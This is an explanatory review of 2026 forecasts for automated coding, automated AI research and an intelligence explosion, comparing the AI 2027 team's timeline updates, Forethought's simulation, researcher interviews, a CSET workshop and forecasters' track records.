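Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's forecasts for automated coding changed a great deal during the year. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire software engineering staff. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had thought. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. With horizons doubling every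 four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports median forecasts, as of August 2026, of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. It also introduces a simpler method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. In Kokotajlo's version, AI made coders twice as fast in August, and the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months. Automated coding requires a speedup of 20, so the gain must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

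The result depends heavily on how much faster AI made coders in August, which nobody has measured well. If it made them only 1.3 times as fast, the date moves to early 2029. If it made them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the date is September 2027.

### How many years of progress in one?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, but doesn't try to predict when it would start. The simulation begins with the same 900-fold increase in research labour as Forethought's interviews (30 copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast). The results depend mainly on three parameters.

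| Parameter | Range | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 to 32, median 8 | How fast progress is at first |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Whether progress then accelerates (r above 1) or slows down |
| Distance to the limits of software | A million-fold to a 10-million-billion-fold gain in efficiency | How long fast progress can last |

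Davidson and Houlden estimate that efficiency gains could amount to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates before software reaches its limit. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. The rest of the range is largely a guess about how far AI could surpass human learning. In their simulation, the returns to software research (r) fall with each doubling of software quality and reach zero at the limit, so growth never becomes infinite.

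They find a roughly 60% chance that the explosion produces at least three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance that it produces at least ten. The chance of three years' progress within four months is about 40%. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to o3.

The initial speedup appears to matter most for these results. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so at a constant pace, software progress would need to be six times as fast to produce three years of total progress in one year, and twenty times as fast to produce ten. They assume the initial speedup is equally likely to fall within each doubling between 2 and 32, which gives a 60% chance that it exceeds six and a 17% chance that it exceeds twenty. The full model, in which the pace can change, gives 57% and 18%, so the cases where progress accelerates and those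 where it slows roughly cancel out over the first year.

Over longer periods, r and the distance to the limits matter more. Davidson and Houlden consider the distance especially uncertain. But the evidence for the initial speedup is also weak, because it comes largely from AI researchers' guesses about hypothetical companies. For example, researchers told the AI 2027 team that their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. With some further assumptions, this implies that the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up software progress 21-fold, well above the model's median of 8.

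The simulation also assumes that the company never pauses to understand its systems, test their safety or assess legal risks. Even so, its forecast is more cautious than AI 2027's. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Their institutions included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford.

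Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about how long this would take and whether growth would then be explosive. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 were sceptical of explosive growth because of technical constraints. Eleven cited computing power as a possible limit, and five cited data. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

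Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics were more likely to think it would take conceptual breakthroughs. One PhD student argued that experts can't reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, so it would be hard to train a model to recognise one.

Company researchers have seen progress at first hand and watched earlier objections fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have a financial interest in high expectations. Academics are more sceptical, but some said that taking an intelligence explosion seriously could damage their reputation or funding, so their scepticism may partly reflect those pressures.

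Field and colleagues interviewed a small sample of people, some found by searching for papers on self-improvement and others through recommendations, so the interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. The interviews also predate the rapid progress of 2026. One company researcher said of METR's time horizons that if the trend held, "you can put it on a calendar", and wondered when the horizons would reach 40 hours. METR's measurements have since reached about a work week, but people still direct the research done at AI companies.

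CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found a similar division at its July 2025 workshop. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible. Those with strong views on the future of automated research tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

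The workshop report describes four ways in which automation could develop:

- Each improvement leads to a bigger one, and progress explodes.
- AI takes over more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- Some tasks resist automation and limit the overall pace.
- Progress is fast, but new kinds of work that only people can do keep appearing.

CSET doubts that new evidence will settle the matter soon, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could see a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI automates more research tasks, people who expect rapid progress see a growing speedup, while sceptics see AI finishing the easy tasks before progress stalls. The most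 informative evidence may also come late, because AI can't fully automate research until it can set research priorities, which may be one of the last abilities it acquires.

### How good have forecasts been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

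| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI 2027: $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
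| Median AI researcher in a 2024 survey: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054 | September 2026 |

Forecasts over shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right for a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test.

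This record is a good reason not to dismiss fast forecasts just because they sound extreme. But many of the misses had the same cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and his own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so forecasts on many benchmarks were too low.

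Most of these forecasts were also about test scores or revenue, and neither measures how much AI speeds up its own development. AI 2027, which did forecast that speedup, instead predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures until at least August. Todd still considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, with progress at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. Forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

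### Extrapolating from Anthropic's data

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by then.

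All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The table shows the dates they get from several methods for a superhuman AI researcher.

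| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speedup per point on a benchmark index | July to December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

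Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Earlier, after the release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to say whether progress was accelerating. He expected an intelligence explosion in three to four years if the existing trend continued and in one to two if progress accelerated.

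The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use the same benchmark data or the same reports from Anthropic's staff. The February 2027 date is particularly uncertain because it comes from the few runs that match METR's estimate, which were very unlikely under the model. If that estimate is too high, the method selects the wrong runs. Lifland and colleagues get a later date when the runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May.

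METR's estimates vary enough to change the conclusion. If the lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, is right and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so this result would give little reason to change a forecast. Outsiders can't check which estimate is better because of Anthropic's redactions.

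In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he at first endorsed METR's findings but has become more sceptical. One reason is the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally reported. He calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best models, which he finds implausible.

He contrasts this with a survey at OpenAI, where the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep using the best models instead of GPT-5.2. The same calculation then gives only about a 1.3-fold speedup. This probably understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already useful for research. But it is good evidence that the reported 12-fold speedup is far too high, and forecasts that extrapolate from such reports contain the same error.

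Tadepalli calculates from Greenblatt's model that if Anthropic's computing power for experiments also grew at twice its usual rate, that growth alone would have made overall progress 1.24 times as fast. In that case, extending the whole acceleration into 2027 assumes that Anthropic can keep increasing its stock of chips just as quickly.

Extrapolating Anthropic's automation data has a different weakness, which is that AI may have automated the easiest research tasks first. If so, the remaining ones could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests. CSET's two groups would disagree about this.

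Forecasts of when AI research will be automated also don't predict when superintelligence will arrive. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, so its results don't show whether an AI that excels at that work would soon surpass experts in other fields. Participants at CSET's workshop disagreed about this too. An AI that learned new tasks from little data could spread quickly to other work, but one that needed many real-world examples or slow physical experiments would take longer.

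Mowshowitz's estimate in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) falls between those of Tadepalli and the AI 2027 team. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.
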